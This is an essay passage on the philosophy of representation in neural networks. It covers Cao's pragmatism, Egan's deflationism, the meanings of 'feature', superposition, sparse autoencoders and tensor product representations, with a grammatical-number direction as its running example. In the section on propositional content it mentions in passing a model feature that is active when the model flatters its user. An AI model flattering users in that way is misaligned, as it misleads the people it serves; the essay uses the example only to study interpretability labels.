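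Identifying the state again is hard. Mace points out in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that to find the same vehicle with different methods, one must already know exactly what one is looking for. Interventions in the brain also change several variables at once, and nobody can hold the rest of the brain fixed. Researchers can avoid the second difficulty in a language model, but not the first. One researcher might define the direction for grammatical number as the difference between the average vectors for plural and singular subjects, and another might take it from the weights of a trained classifier. Both directions could predict number well and still differ. A pragmatist can accept both as candidates, each relative to its own probe, but this won't satisfy someone who wants to know which one the model really uses.

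Harding says in a footnote that her approach, which she calls "operationalisation first", could be thought of as a form of Cao's pragmatism. It takes conditions on representation that most philosophers of cognitive science already accept, such as the system using the information, and turns them into experiments. She presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a new theory, though she thinks practitioners can often treat them as a rough definition. Like Cao, she judges a representational claim by what a researcher can detect and change in a particular setting, with a chosen task and a chosen set of labels such as "singular" and "plural".

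The resemblance need not go further, because nothing in Harding's experiments requires the researcher's purposes to help make the claim true. A realist could run the same experiments and treat the results as evidence of a fact that was there all along. Harding intends this, since she hopes people with different theories will adapt her framework to their own.

### Four notions of representation

In the slides for a Dublin talk, *What are representations for?* (2022), Cao distinguishes at least four notions of representation and gives each its own role in explanation. The last column of the table shows how each notion applies to the number direction.

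| Notion | Role in explanation | What it would mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Mental representation: thoughts and experiences that a person can introspect | Something neuroscience has to explain, and which may itself explain behaviour | The model is thinking of several keys |
| A pattern of neural activity, picked out by how it covaries with a variable of interest | A term for a complex physical event | The component is positive when the subject is plural |
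| Anything with a certain functional role, such as carrying information for a user | A possible bridge between mechanism and psychology | Later layers rely on the component as a stand-in for the subject's number |
| A scheme that maps a class of contents to a class of physical configurations | An abstract mapping that is useful because it is systematic | Positive values mean plural and negative values mean singular |

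Cao associates mental representation with everyday speech, patterns of activity with neuroscientists, functional roles with philosophers and psychologists, and mapping schemes with computational work. The same author may use several of these notions in one paragraph. As an exercise, Cao labels uses of "representation" in a textbook passage about vision. The passage says that a list of the voltages of some hundred million photoreceptors is an awkward representation of the visual world, and that the brain constructs more useful ones from it. Her labels change from one notion to another within a few lines, and she leaves open whether one occurrence means a mental representation or a functional role.

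Evidence for one notion of representation is easy to mistake for evidence for another. A probe that predicts number from activation vectors shows that they covary with number, but showing that later layers rely on this takes an intervention. Neither result shows whether the model has thoughts. In the podcast, Cao accepted that neuroscientists could keep using "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representation, provided they keep the uses apart, as if each had its own index. She objected only to switching between them and pretending to have an explanation. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) does use subscripts, one for states that function as representations within a system and another for whatever stands in a representational relation to something.

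In the slides, Cao also asks why we need representations at all, given that we can describe the brain in purely physical terms. She quotes the neuroscientist Florian Engert, who sees the problem as only one of translating incoming spikes into outgoing spikes. She lists three possible answers. The notion of representation may connect mechanism with psychology. It may be shorthand for complicated combinations of physical states, which is what the sceptic about induction heads believes. Or the term may have taken on too many meanings to be helpful.

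Another slide says that not all useful biological processes involve representations. It cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny's idea of decoupled representations, which are internal states that track some aspect of the world but do not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. This idea gives a reason to prefer some descriptions to others. If the number direction affects only the choice between "is" and "are", one could equally well call it a switch for the verb. If it also affects pronouns and the answer to "How many keys were there?", "the subject is plural" is a better description than "say 'are'" because it covers all these effects.

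### Use by the system and use by the researcher

"Use" has two meanings in this debate. A system uses an internal state when later processing depends on it in the right way. A researcher may use the same state, for example to decode a property from it or to steer the model. The researcher may also use the concept of representation to organise an explanation.

A researcher can use information that the model itself doesn't use. For example, a researcher might train an excellent probe for grammatical number on a layer whose information about number has no effect on the rest of the model. Conversely, a model might rely on a direction that nobody has found. On one version of pragmatism, a representation is whatever we *could* identify and manipulate, so the undiscovered direction already is one. A realist can accept that version, but not one on which a representation's status depends on what researchers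 are actually trying to explain, because the direction would then become a representation only when somebody took an interest in it.

It isn't obvious which version Cao holds. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, reports that on her view, whether a state is a representation depends on the explanatory context and on how scientists use the state, which suggests the second. But he also quotes her summary, which gives conditions that activity must meet to "count as a representation". Cao might well reply that the context determines which role we are asking about, and that whether a state plays that role is an ordinary matter of fact.

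Another question is whether a state counts as a representation when a system could use it but isn't using it now. Baker and colleagues organise their comparison between fields around "use and usability". Krakauer and Cao disagreed about the question in the podcast. Krakauer said that representation happens at the moment of use, so a phone number that you know but aren't recalling is only information that your brain could turn into a representation. He said the same of a document on a switched-off computer. Cao thought the document was definitely there. She distinguished unstructured information that a system could never use from information in a standard format with an established retrieval mechanism, and thought the latter was much closer to a representation in current use.

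The disagreement matters for the number direction because English verbs often don't mark number. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", the verb would have the same form if there were only one key. Suppose the component is 3 here as well and that nothing later in the sentence depends on it. By Krakauer's standard, the model doesn't represent the subject as plural on this occasion. By Cao's, it plausibly does, because the component is in its usual format and the model would have used it to choose the form of a present-tense verb. Interpretability researchers describe directions for all inputs at once, which fits better with Cao's standard.

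### Realism

Realists hold that an internal state represents a property if it stands in the right relation to that property, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. They disagree about what that relation is. Nicholas Shea, whose theory is among the most developed, bases this relation on information that explains how a system performs the tasks that selection or learning has shaped it to perform.

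One argument for realism is that content explains some things better than anything else does. Yetman takes an example from Shea, a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. Saying that the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it explains all the routes at once, whereas a description of the neural and muscular events would be different for each one. Similarly, "the later layers respond to the subject's number" covers "keys", "children" and "two of them". Heemskerk (2025) also defends content as explanatory.

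Shea goes further and says that correct representation explains success and incorrect representation explains failure. Yetman finds this too strong. Someone who has a good map but aligns its compass rose backwards will reliably get lost, and the accurate map helps explain this failure. Similarly, a model could have an accurate number direction but choose the wrong verb almost every time because a later layer reads that direction backwards.

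Another argument is that representations have causes and effects, which experimenters can observe and manipulate. Poldrack concludes that the representations in both biological and artificial neural networks are legitimate in the philosophical sense. Richmond objects that the causal argument proves the existence of the wrong thing. If reversing the component makes the model output "is", that shows the component has effects, which everyone in the debate already accepts, including those who deny that it stands for anything apart from our descriptions of it.

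### Egan's deflationary account

Frances Egan, for example, accepts the vehicle and deflates the content. Egan explains this in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* with a machine that adds. One mapping sorts its physical states into groups that serve as numerals, and another assigns numbers to the numerals. When the machine is in the states for 2 and 3, it goes into the state for 5. The numerals are the vehicles, and Egan thinks they are as real as genes. In our language model, the first mapping would group all vectors with a positive component along the number direction, and the second would assign "plural" to the group.

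Egan's case against a real content relation starts from a well-known example. A frog has an internal state that makes its tongue shoot out at passing flies. Philosophers have variously proposed that the state represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. The facts about causes and biological functions fit all three, and Egan thinks no theory has succeeded in singling one out using only such facts. Scientists choose among them according to what they want to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" suits an account of its visual system.

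Egan then argues that the explanation doesn't need the content. Her "theory proper" specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and what the internal states covary with in normal conditions. For the number direction, it would specify that the component is usually positive when the subject is plural, how earlier layers produce that component, and how later layers turn it into a higher score for "are". This explains why the model usually chooses the right verb and sometimes doesn't. Egan calls "the direction represents number" an intentional gloss. The gloss connects the arithmetic with the ability we wanted to understand, helps us keep track of what is going on, and may stand in for a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet.

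This doesn't make every interpretation acceptable. Egan says that nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as stock prices unless those states tracked the market, and that the theorist must also explain how the system uses them in exercising the ability in question. The account also allows for error. Once we have settled on "fly" as the content for our purposes, a frog that goes into the state when no fly is around misrepresents something else as a fly.

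If Egan is right, we could accept Harding's error theory and still keep the algorithmic level, because Egan puts algorithms and structures in the theory proper, where they remain even if attributions of content are false. The sceptic's three-sentence account of the induction head is a good example of an algorithm described without attributing content.

A realist will reply that Egan's theory proper reintroduces content when it mentions covariation with the subject's number, because that covariation is what unifies the cases. Egan can agree that "number" belongs in the description of the covariation and still deny that the state is *about* number. I think Egan's position is more convincing than the realist's for simple cases such as the number direction, where the covariation and the arithmetic leave little for aboutness to explain.

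 The reply has more force where nobody can write down what the state covaries with except by naming the property.

Other critics doubt that one can be a realist about vehicles alone. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with some content, then revise their ideas of both together, so Egan can't treat content as an addition from outside the theory. They expect her view to collapse either into pragmatism about both vehicles and content, which they attribute to Cao, or into full realism. Our researcher did find the number direction by sorting sentences into singular and plural, but could then drop those labels and still describe the arithmetic exactly. Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory of the brain might do without content in this way. That possibility is much less remote for a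 language model, because researchers can inspect every weight and activation.

In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander argues more broadly that pragmatism about content turns into one of its rivals under scrutiny. If being a representation is a trivial status, the pragmatist seems to agree with those who say there are no representations. If it is a substantial status, realists can include the pragmatist's conditions in their own definition of representation.

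### Asking what the notion does for a science

Richmond's solution is to ask what scientists can do with the notion of representation that they couldn't do without it, instead of asking what representation is. He calls this methodological nominalism. Philosophers usually assume that representational explanations work by attributing a special property to part of the brain, and then try to define that property.

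Cao argues that representational claims let researchers use one domain as a model of another. Suppose you find an unfamiliar computer on a beach. You would probably think of its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates, because the structure of logic then gives you hypotheses about how the parts affect each other. Similarly, when neuroscientists say that a brain area represents faces, they use the relation between an object's visible features and its being a face as a model of what the area does. A researcher explaining subject-verb agreement in a transformer borrows from grammar. Present-tense verbs agree with their subjects, so the researcher looks for a part of the model that finds the subject, a part that registers whether it is singular or plural, and a part that selects the verb.

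On this account, "misrepresentation" refers to cases where the system departs from the borrowed structure. Scientists can often ignore these cases, as mineralogists ignore flaws in a crystal. But some are informative, as when people see faces in electrical outlets, and a good model should include those. The error with "The key to the cabinets" is worth including if it is part of a regular pattern.

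Richmond says he is a realist: he thinks the component exists and that claims about its causes and effects are true or false. He compares the notion of representation to "fish" and "tree", which biologists cannot neatly define but which occur in good explanations of why fish numbers fell when trees disappeared. He also admits that his account would be hopeless as a definition, because one person's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, is an excellent model of another's, but nobody thinks that they represent each other. So Richmond doesn't tell us whether the direction literally represents number, but he thinks we can understand and assess the explanation without knowing.

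Zoe Drayson takes representations to be theoretical posits, entities that a scientific theory postulates, as physicists postulated the neutrino long before anyone detected one. Our reasons for believing in representations are then our reasons for believing the theories that mention them. Drayson argues that people on both sides have tried and failed to settle whether representations exist without discussing the status of these theories. The claim that the component along the number direction stands for the plurality of the subject is part of a theory of how the model works, and we have as much reason to believe it as we have to believe that theory. It is easy to see why one might want to avoid discussing the theory, since we can measure the component to as many decimal places as we like, but the measurement doesn't establish what the component stands for.

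### How scientists apply the word

The philosophers in this debate all appeal to scientific practice. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tested how researchers apply the concept. In the podcast, Machery said they sent 12,000 to 15,000 emails to get about 800 responses from psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers.

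Participants read short descriptions of experiments. In one, a person in a brain scanner sees pictures of faces, cars and other things, and part of the brain becomes active. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the activity represented the stimulus, was about it, carried information about it, and so on. Favela and Machery varied the descriptions to test whether the ratings depended on how large the active part of the brain was, how reliably the stimulus caused the activity, and whether the activity had a function in a wider network.

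Many answers to the questions about representation fell near the middle of the scale. Participants were much more comfortable saying that the brain responded to a stimulus or processed it. They were very reluctant to say that brain activity misrepresented anything, even when a house triggered the activity typical of faces. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept is unclear, because researchers who use it commit themselves to little, and confused, because it doesn't distinguish representations from natural signs. Smoke, a natural sign of fire, can't be wrong about it in the way a map can be wrong about a city.

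Favela and Machery considered three responses: reform the concept of representation, eliminate it, or work out why science can proceed with it as it is. Favela prefers elimination. Machery has become sceptical of reform because scientists tend to ignore or distort the definitions philosophers offer. Both suggested that vagueness may even help by letting people in different fields talk to each other, as it perhaps did with "gene".

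The survey provoked several objections. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Ben Baker disliked their label for the mere widespread use of the concept when it is unclear what theoretical commitments come with it. He also thought that "detect" should have been among the alternatives. Favela and Machery replied in *Reply to Ben Baker* that their point was precisely that researchers are committed to representations but "do not really know" what the word means.

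According to Middlebrooks, who hosted the podcast, Cao's published reply was that researchers can use the word confidently in various ways that the survey may not have captured. In the discussion, she suggested that differences between subfields matter most. In systems neuroscience, the word often refers to whatever activity is present. People from computer science use it in the thin sense, to follow how information changes from one stage to the next. Machery said the sample was too small to compare subfields, so we can't tell from the survey whether she is right. A middling average could come from people who are all unsure, or from groups who mean different things.

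Egan offered another explanation, that neuroscientists mostly mean correlation or causation and say "representation" because it connects their results with abilities such as seeing, at which one can succeed or fail. Machery replied that the data count against this, since participants readily accepted causal descriptions but hesitated over representational ones. Krakauer added that researchers rarely say that a muscle's sensors represent its position, but will use the word for the same sort of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, where the tasks are more cognitive. Machery thought one could test this by analysing published texts. Richmond objects that surveys of this kind ask what scientists think a representation is, whereas he would rather know what they do with the notion.

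The reluctance about misrepresentation is the survey result most relevant to language models. Harding's explanation of BERT's mistake depends on the model having misrepresented "waltzes". If neuroscientists use "represents" without allowing for error, interpretability researchers who borrow the word from them may not be claiming that a model can misrepresent anything. However, the survey didn't include interpretability researchers, and what people are willing to say about a brain scan doesn't determine what an explanation needs in order to be true.

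### What a researcher would do differently

On all of these views, the researcher first has to check that the direction covaries with number, reverse the component, and vary the subject and the nearest noun separately. The views differ on what the researcher should do with the results. Suppose the component follows the subject in 95 sentences out of 100 and the nearest noun in the other 5, including "The key to the cabinets".

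A follower of Egan would report these figures along with the arithmetic and choose a label to suit the question. "Subject number" is better for explaining why the model usually gets the verb right, and "number of a nearby noun" is better for explaining the five errors. Two papers that used different labels would not contradict each other if they reported the same figures.

Richmond would have the researcher treat the labels as competing models and ask which predicts more with fewer exceptions. He describes a similar case in the hippocampus, where activity correlates both with where a mouse is and with which way it intends to turn. The correlation with turning turned out to exist only because mice tend to move to one side before they turn, so location is the better model. Someone who regards representations as posits would ask whether a theory that includes the direction also predicts how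 the transformer handles questions and relative clauses.

Under Cao's pragmatism, the researcher has to say at the start what the label is for and which probe picked out the direction. The researcher would also look for side effects, since a reversal that changed the topic as well as the verb would be harder to understand as a change of number. If another probe found a somewhat different direction, the researcher would test it separately before giving it the same label.

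For a realist, the five errors also raise the question of whether the direction misrepresented the subject or correctly represented the nearest noun. Repairing the model doesn't require an answer, because the causal facts already show how to change either the layers that produce the component or those that read it, and either repair could work. The realist needs something other than these facts to settle the content, perhaps what training selected the direction to do.

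## Two meanings of "feature": internal vector and represented property

A researcher who had found the number direction would probably call it a feature of the model. The same researcher might also call grammatical number a feature, as linguists do. The direction is a vector inside the model, and the researcher can reverse or delete it without changing grammatical number, which is a property of language.

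### Definitions in use

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four things inside a network that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit. They define a feature geometrically, as any subspace of a layer's representation, and leave it to experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, also put features inside the model. They suppose that there is a basic set of meaningful directions and write, "We call these directions features".

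*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, defines a feature as a pattern in the input that some layer encodes. The "feature vector" is the direction that encodes the pattern, and the "feature activation" is the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. In these terms, plurality is the feature, the number direction is the feature vector, and the component of 3 along that direction after "The keys to the cabinet" is the feature activation.

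Other definitions are harder to assign to one meaning. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the "fundamental units of neural network representations" that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and compare them to the cells of an organism. A unit of representation could be either an internal vector or the property it represents. Elsewhere in the same section, Bereska and Gavves describe features as measurable properties of a phenomenon, then recommend defining them as "independent model components".

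Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three definitions of a feature and are not fully satisfied with any of them. A feature could be any function of the input, but then a mixture of "cat" and "car" would be as good a feature as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. They settle for properties of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. This definition makes a feature a property, but their example is curve detectors, which occur reliably in vision models "and so are a feature", and a curve detector is the neuron that detects the property of being a curve.

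### Williams's diagnosis

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) argues that researchers use the word "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. Williams collects sentences that show both uses. In *Zoom In*, for instance, Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which can be true only of something in the network. They also write of neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", and these features, such as heads, belong to the dogs.

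Separating the two meanings of "feature" lets researchers ask two different questions about an image classifier. One is about content: whether the classifier represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things. The other is about vehicles, meaning which layer carries the representation and whether it uses single neurons or directions. A researcher could know exactly which direction matters and still be wrong about whether it represents dogs.

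A reader of Williams's essay replied that the ambiguity may do little harm, because in both senses a feature is one of the parts we divide a whole into. The reader worried more about confusing features found from the statistics of activations with features found from their effect on the whole computation. That worry is fair, but the first ambiguity can also do harm. Someone who says "the model has a deception feature" may mean that researchers found a direction and "deception" was the best available label for it, or may mean that the model represents deception. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

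Barez and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using "feature" only for the structure inside the model and calling what that structure corresponds to a "concept". They allow for concepts that no human has a word for.

### Directions as vehicles

The most common view about vehicles is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that the vehicles are directions, and that an activation vector is approximately a sum of them:

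h(x) ≈ Σ_i α_i(x) φ_i

Here h(x) is the activation vector for input x, φ_i is the direction for the i-th property, and α_i(x) is the strength of that property in x. The dot product of φ_i and h(x) gives an estimate of this strength. The strong version of the hypothesis applies this description to every concept the model has, and the weak version only to some.

The property itself, such as being the plural subject of a sentence, may depend on the text in a complicated way. Only the step from the strengths of properties to activation vectors has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect this linearity in neural networks. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking the dot product of its input and its weights, so it can pick out a property in a single step if that property has its own direction.

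There is good evidence for the weak version, including the success of linear probes and of steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Barez and colleagues also cite many counterexamples and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

One apparent counterexample shows how a claim about vehicles can depend on a claim about content. A group led by Kenneth Li trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could decode the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activations, but not well from directions. Neel Nanda then found a direction for a different property, whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether the network's vehicles looked linear therefore depended on which property researchers tested for. The two results are consistent. If the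 reading along Nanda's direction is 1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, getting the colour requires multiplying the reading by 1 or −1 depending on whose turn it is, and no single direction gives that product.

### Three directions in two dimensions

A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. But suppose a model needs to keep track of three properties, A, B and C, and has only two numbers to do it with. It can space three directions evenly around a circle:

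a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each property interferes with the readings for the others.

| Properties present | Activation vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A is present, the model can remove the interference with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The readings are then correctly 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, their readings are half what they should be, while the reading for C is still 0. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the readings are the same as when none of them is present.

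This arrangement, called superposition, works well if the properties rarely occur together. If each of three properties is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 inputs out of 10,000. Superposition becomes much more effective in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

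Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained a network to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it arranged all five as a pentagon.

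In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a positive dot product of about 0.31, so an input with one property gives small positive readings for two others that are absent. Whether the model has misrepresented the input depends on how later layers use those readings. If readings that small have no effect on later layers, the model does not seem to have made a mistake.

Nobody has established that large language models use superposition. The main evidence is that they contain many neurons that each respond to unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise in other ways.

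### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidate vehicles

If a model does use superposition, a researcher has to recover the directions from activation vectors alone, without knowing which properties were present. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps. It first computes a strength f_i for each entry in its dictionary, and then adds up the entries' directions d_i in proportion to those strengths:

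f(h) = ReLU(W_e(h − b) + b_e)

ĥ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

W_e is a matrix, b and b_e are constant vectors, and training sets all of these along with the directions. The loss that training minimises, averaged over a large number of activation vectors, is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term penalises differences between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second penalises large strengths, so that the autoencoder leaves most of them at zero for any one input. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Counting the non-zero strengths would be a more direct penalty, but a count doesn't change when a strength changes slightly, so it would provide no gradient for adjusting that strength. Researchers also usually keep every direction d_i at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without making any more of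 the strengths zero.

Bricken and colleagues used this method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail.

The penalty doesn't always favour the directions we want. Take the activation vector for A and B in the table, which also has length 1. An autoencoder can represent it as a plus b, with a penalty of 2λ, or add a dictionary entry in its direction, with a penalty of λ. If A and B often occur together and the dictionary has room, the extra entry may be worth adding. This is one reason dictionaries of different sizes can decompose the same activations differently.

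The loss also has no term for words, properties or the model's output. Training a sparse autoencoder therefore identifies candidate vehicles but doesn't show what they represent or whether the model uses them. Because the features' effects on the output played no part in training the autoencoder, Bricken and colleagues used them as an independent check on its results. But they took no position on whether models are really composed of these features or whether the features are just a convenient description after the fact.

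### Labels and one well-measured case

To label a dictionary entry, researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages in which the entry is most active, and describe what the passages have in common. Dictionaries can have millions of entries, so a language model often writes the descriptions. Researchers can score a description by how well it predicts the entry's activity on new text.

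According to Joshi and colleagues, a good score shows that the description separates text that activates the entry from text that doesn't, but it doesn't establish that the entry has the causal role the label implies. Descriptions can score well even on random structures. Labels based on the strongest activations also may not fit the weaker ones. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from such a mismatch. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet also responds to other bridges.

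Bricken and colleagues checked some labels much more thoroughly. One of their features responds to Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. The script occupies its own blocks of character codes, so they could score each token by how likely it was to be part of such text, without relying on anyone's impression of the examples. They measured the following:

- Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active.
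- That share is only 25 per cent when the feature is barely active, and rises to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5.
- Over about 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the score for Arabic script is 0.74.

The feature is thus very specific to its label, at least when it is strongly active. It is less sensitive, and misses some of the script. In a random sample, it missed all five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different feature responded instead. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character in two, the feature usually responds only to the second part. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example because it was easy to analyse. Most features have labels such as "fantasy games", for which nobody can write a comparable test.

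The 19 per cent of cases in which the feature is active on something else may be errors, in which the model represents text as Arabic script when it isn't. They may be interference of the kind in the pentagon, too weak to affect the model's behaviour. Or the label may be slightly wrong, and what the feature actually represents may include these cases. As with the number direction, we can't tell which explanation is right from how often the label fits.

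### Descriptions and instructions

So far the label has come from what activates the feature, but the Arabic feature also makes the model more likely to produce Arabic script. When Bricken and colleagues set it to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they fixed it at its highest observed value and gave the model a list of numbers from 1 to 10, the continuation changed to Arabic script. So, as with the vector that the previous-token head adds, the feature's content could be a description, "this text is in Arabic script", or an instruction, "continue in Arabic script".

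A feature might both describe and direct. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1995 that simple signals often do both. With a food call, a hen tells her chicks that there is food here and also to come and eat it, and the chicks don't need to separate the two. The Arabic feature is a plausible case, because in a one-layer model the MLP's output goes straight into the scores for the next token, and there is no later layer that could use the description for anything else.

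The two readings differ more clearly when a feature responds to one thing and promotes another. For example, a feature might become active after an opening bracket and raise the score of the closing bracket. If it stays equally active through a twenty-word parenthesis, and other components determine when to close it, then "a bracket is open" is the better label. If it becomes active only at the end of the parenthesis, "close the bracket" is better. The label affects what counts as misrepresentation. If the feature is active when no bracket is open, "a bracket is open" is false, while "close the bracket" is at worst a bad instruction.

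*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) draws an analogy with the nervous system, which has sensory areas, motor areas and areas for internal processing. Some features may concern the input, others the output and others the steps in between, perhaps all in the same layer. If so, a researcher who labels every feature from the text that activates it will mislabel those that concern the output or the steps in between. This may help explain why a direction that predicts a property well sometimes controls the model's behaviour poorly.

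### Polysemantic neurons and grouped nodes

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. According to the superposition account, the vehicles are directions that involve many neurons, and this neuron contributes to at least four of them. Later layers can distinguish the four by the activity of the other neurons, but not by this neuron's activity alone. This is a better account than treating the neuron itself as a vehicle, which would require its content to be something like "a citation or dialogue or an HTTP request or Korean".

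That answer doesn't fit every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to the first kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly and has to guess among three tokens for the rest, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to the first two kinds, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to both. The model has no other neuron to distinguish the two kinds, so "the first kind or the second" seems to be exactly what this one represents. Knowing what activates a polysemantic neuron isn't enough to tell which of the two cases it belongs to.

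An attribution graph is a circuit for a single prompt. Its nodes are features, and its connections are the contributions of one feature to another. The features usually come from a substitute network that researchers train to imitate the model's MLPs. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To make them readable, they grouped related features by hand and gave each group one label. In the graph for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one group has the descriptive label "Texas", a word that isn't in the prompt, and another has a label phrased as an instruction, "say Austin".

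Unlike the polysemantic neuron, which seemed to be one vehicle with several contents, "Texas" is one content carried by several vehicles. The researchers grouped these features partly by meaning, so their shared content is not an independent finding. The group may still be a vehicle in its own right. Suppose it contains three features with activations of 2, 1 and 0.5. If a later component responds only to their total of 3.5, and would respond in the same way to 0.5, 1 and 2, the features are interchangeable for that component and the group is a real unit of the computation. If each feature affects a different later component, "Texas" is more like a label for a set of separate features.

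### Properties, propositions and how parts combine

The contents so far have all been short phrases, such as "Arabic script" or "Texas". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) objects that this leaves out what we most need to know. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". These share the same two concepts but are different propositions, a proposition being what a whole sentence expresses. Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a model may treat it as a fact, a goal or a supposition. Philosophers call these ways of treating a proposition "propositional attitudes".

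Chalmers thinks the word "feature" hides differences between features. A feature labeled "Rwanda" probably corresponds to a concept. Another, which indicates that some code is unsafe, may correspond to a proposition, and one that indicated the model's own uncertainty would correspond to an attitude. Anthropic's sycophancy feature is active when the model flatters its user, but a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this feature may just mark a trait of the model without representing anything.

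A feature whose only content is "the Golden Gate Bridge" could never misrepresent anything, because that content is neither true nor false. When we call the feature wrong for responding to a different bridge, we are already treating its content as a proposition, roughly "this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge". Similarly, BERT can be mistaken about "waltzes" only if it represents that *this word* is a verb, rather than just "verb". The vector's position in the text may supply "this word", in which case the vehicle is the direction together with the position.

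Most propositions need more structure than that. If an activation vector were only a sum of concept vectors, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would come out the same. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test an older proposal for solving this problem, the tensor product representation. It gives every word a filler vector f and every place in the sentence a role vector r, multiplies each filler by its role, and adds up the products:

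h = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

The product f ⊗ r is a table with a row for each number in f and a column for each number in r. Let "actor" be (1, 0) and "chef" (0, 1), let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1), and leave out the verb. A plain sum of the two words is (1, 1) in either order. With roles, the order makes a difference:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
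| The chef will see the actor | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Multiplying the table by the subject role gives the subject. Here, this picks out the first column, which is (1, 0), or "actor", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "chef", for the second.

Zhang and McCoy trained encoders of this form to reproduce the internal vectors of existing networks. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, replacing the original vector with the encoder's still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time. On simple sentences with 77 occupations and 5 verbs, the encoders accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in models built to produce sentence embeddings, and over 60 per cent in three language models, measured at the full stop. The result for language models is weaker, and Zhang and McCoy used only one sentence form, with roles they had specified in advance. It is still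 good evidence that these vectors contain more structure than an unordered set of concepts.

If the proposal is right, some dictionary features may be labelled too simply. A sparse autoencoder adds directions and has no operation for combining a filler with a role, so it may need one entry for "actor as subject" and another for "actor as object". Covering 77 occupations in two roles would then take 154 entries, while the tensor product needs only 77 fillers and 2 roles. A researcher who labelled both entries "actor" would miss the information about who sees whom. Subject and object roles would not be enough to represent attitudes, since "the actor will see the chef" has the same subject, verb and object whether the model treats it as a fact or as a goal.

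## Conditions for an internal state to represent a property

It is easy to label a direction "number" or "Arabic script", and harder to show that the direction represents what the label names. Harding proposes three criteria and turns each of them into a test. Take a system that performs some task, such as choosing verbs that agree with their subjects, and collect the activation vectors it computes at one layer and position for all the inputs in the task. Harding calls this collection a pattern of activations, and suggests that it represents a property if it meets these criteria:

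- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
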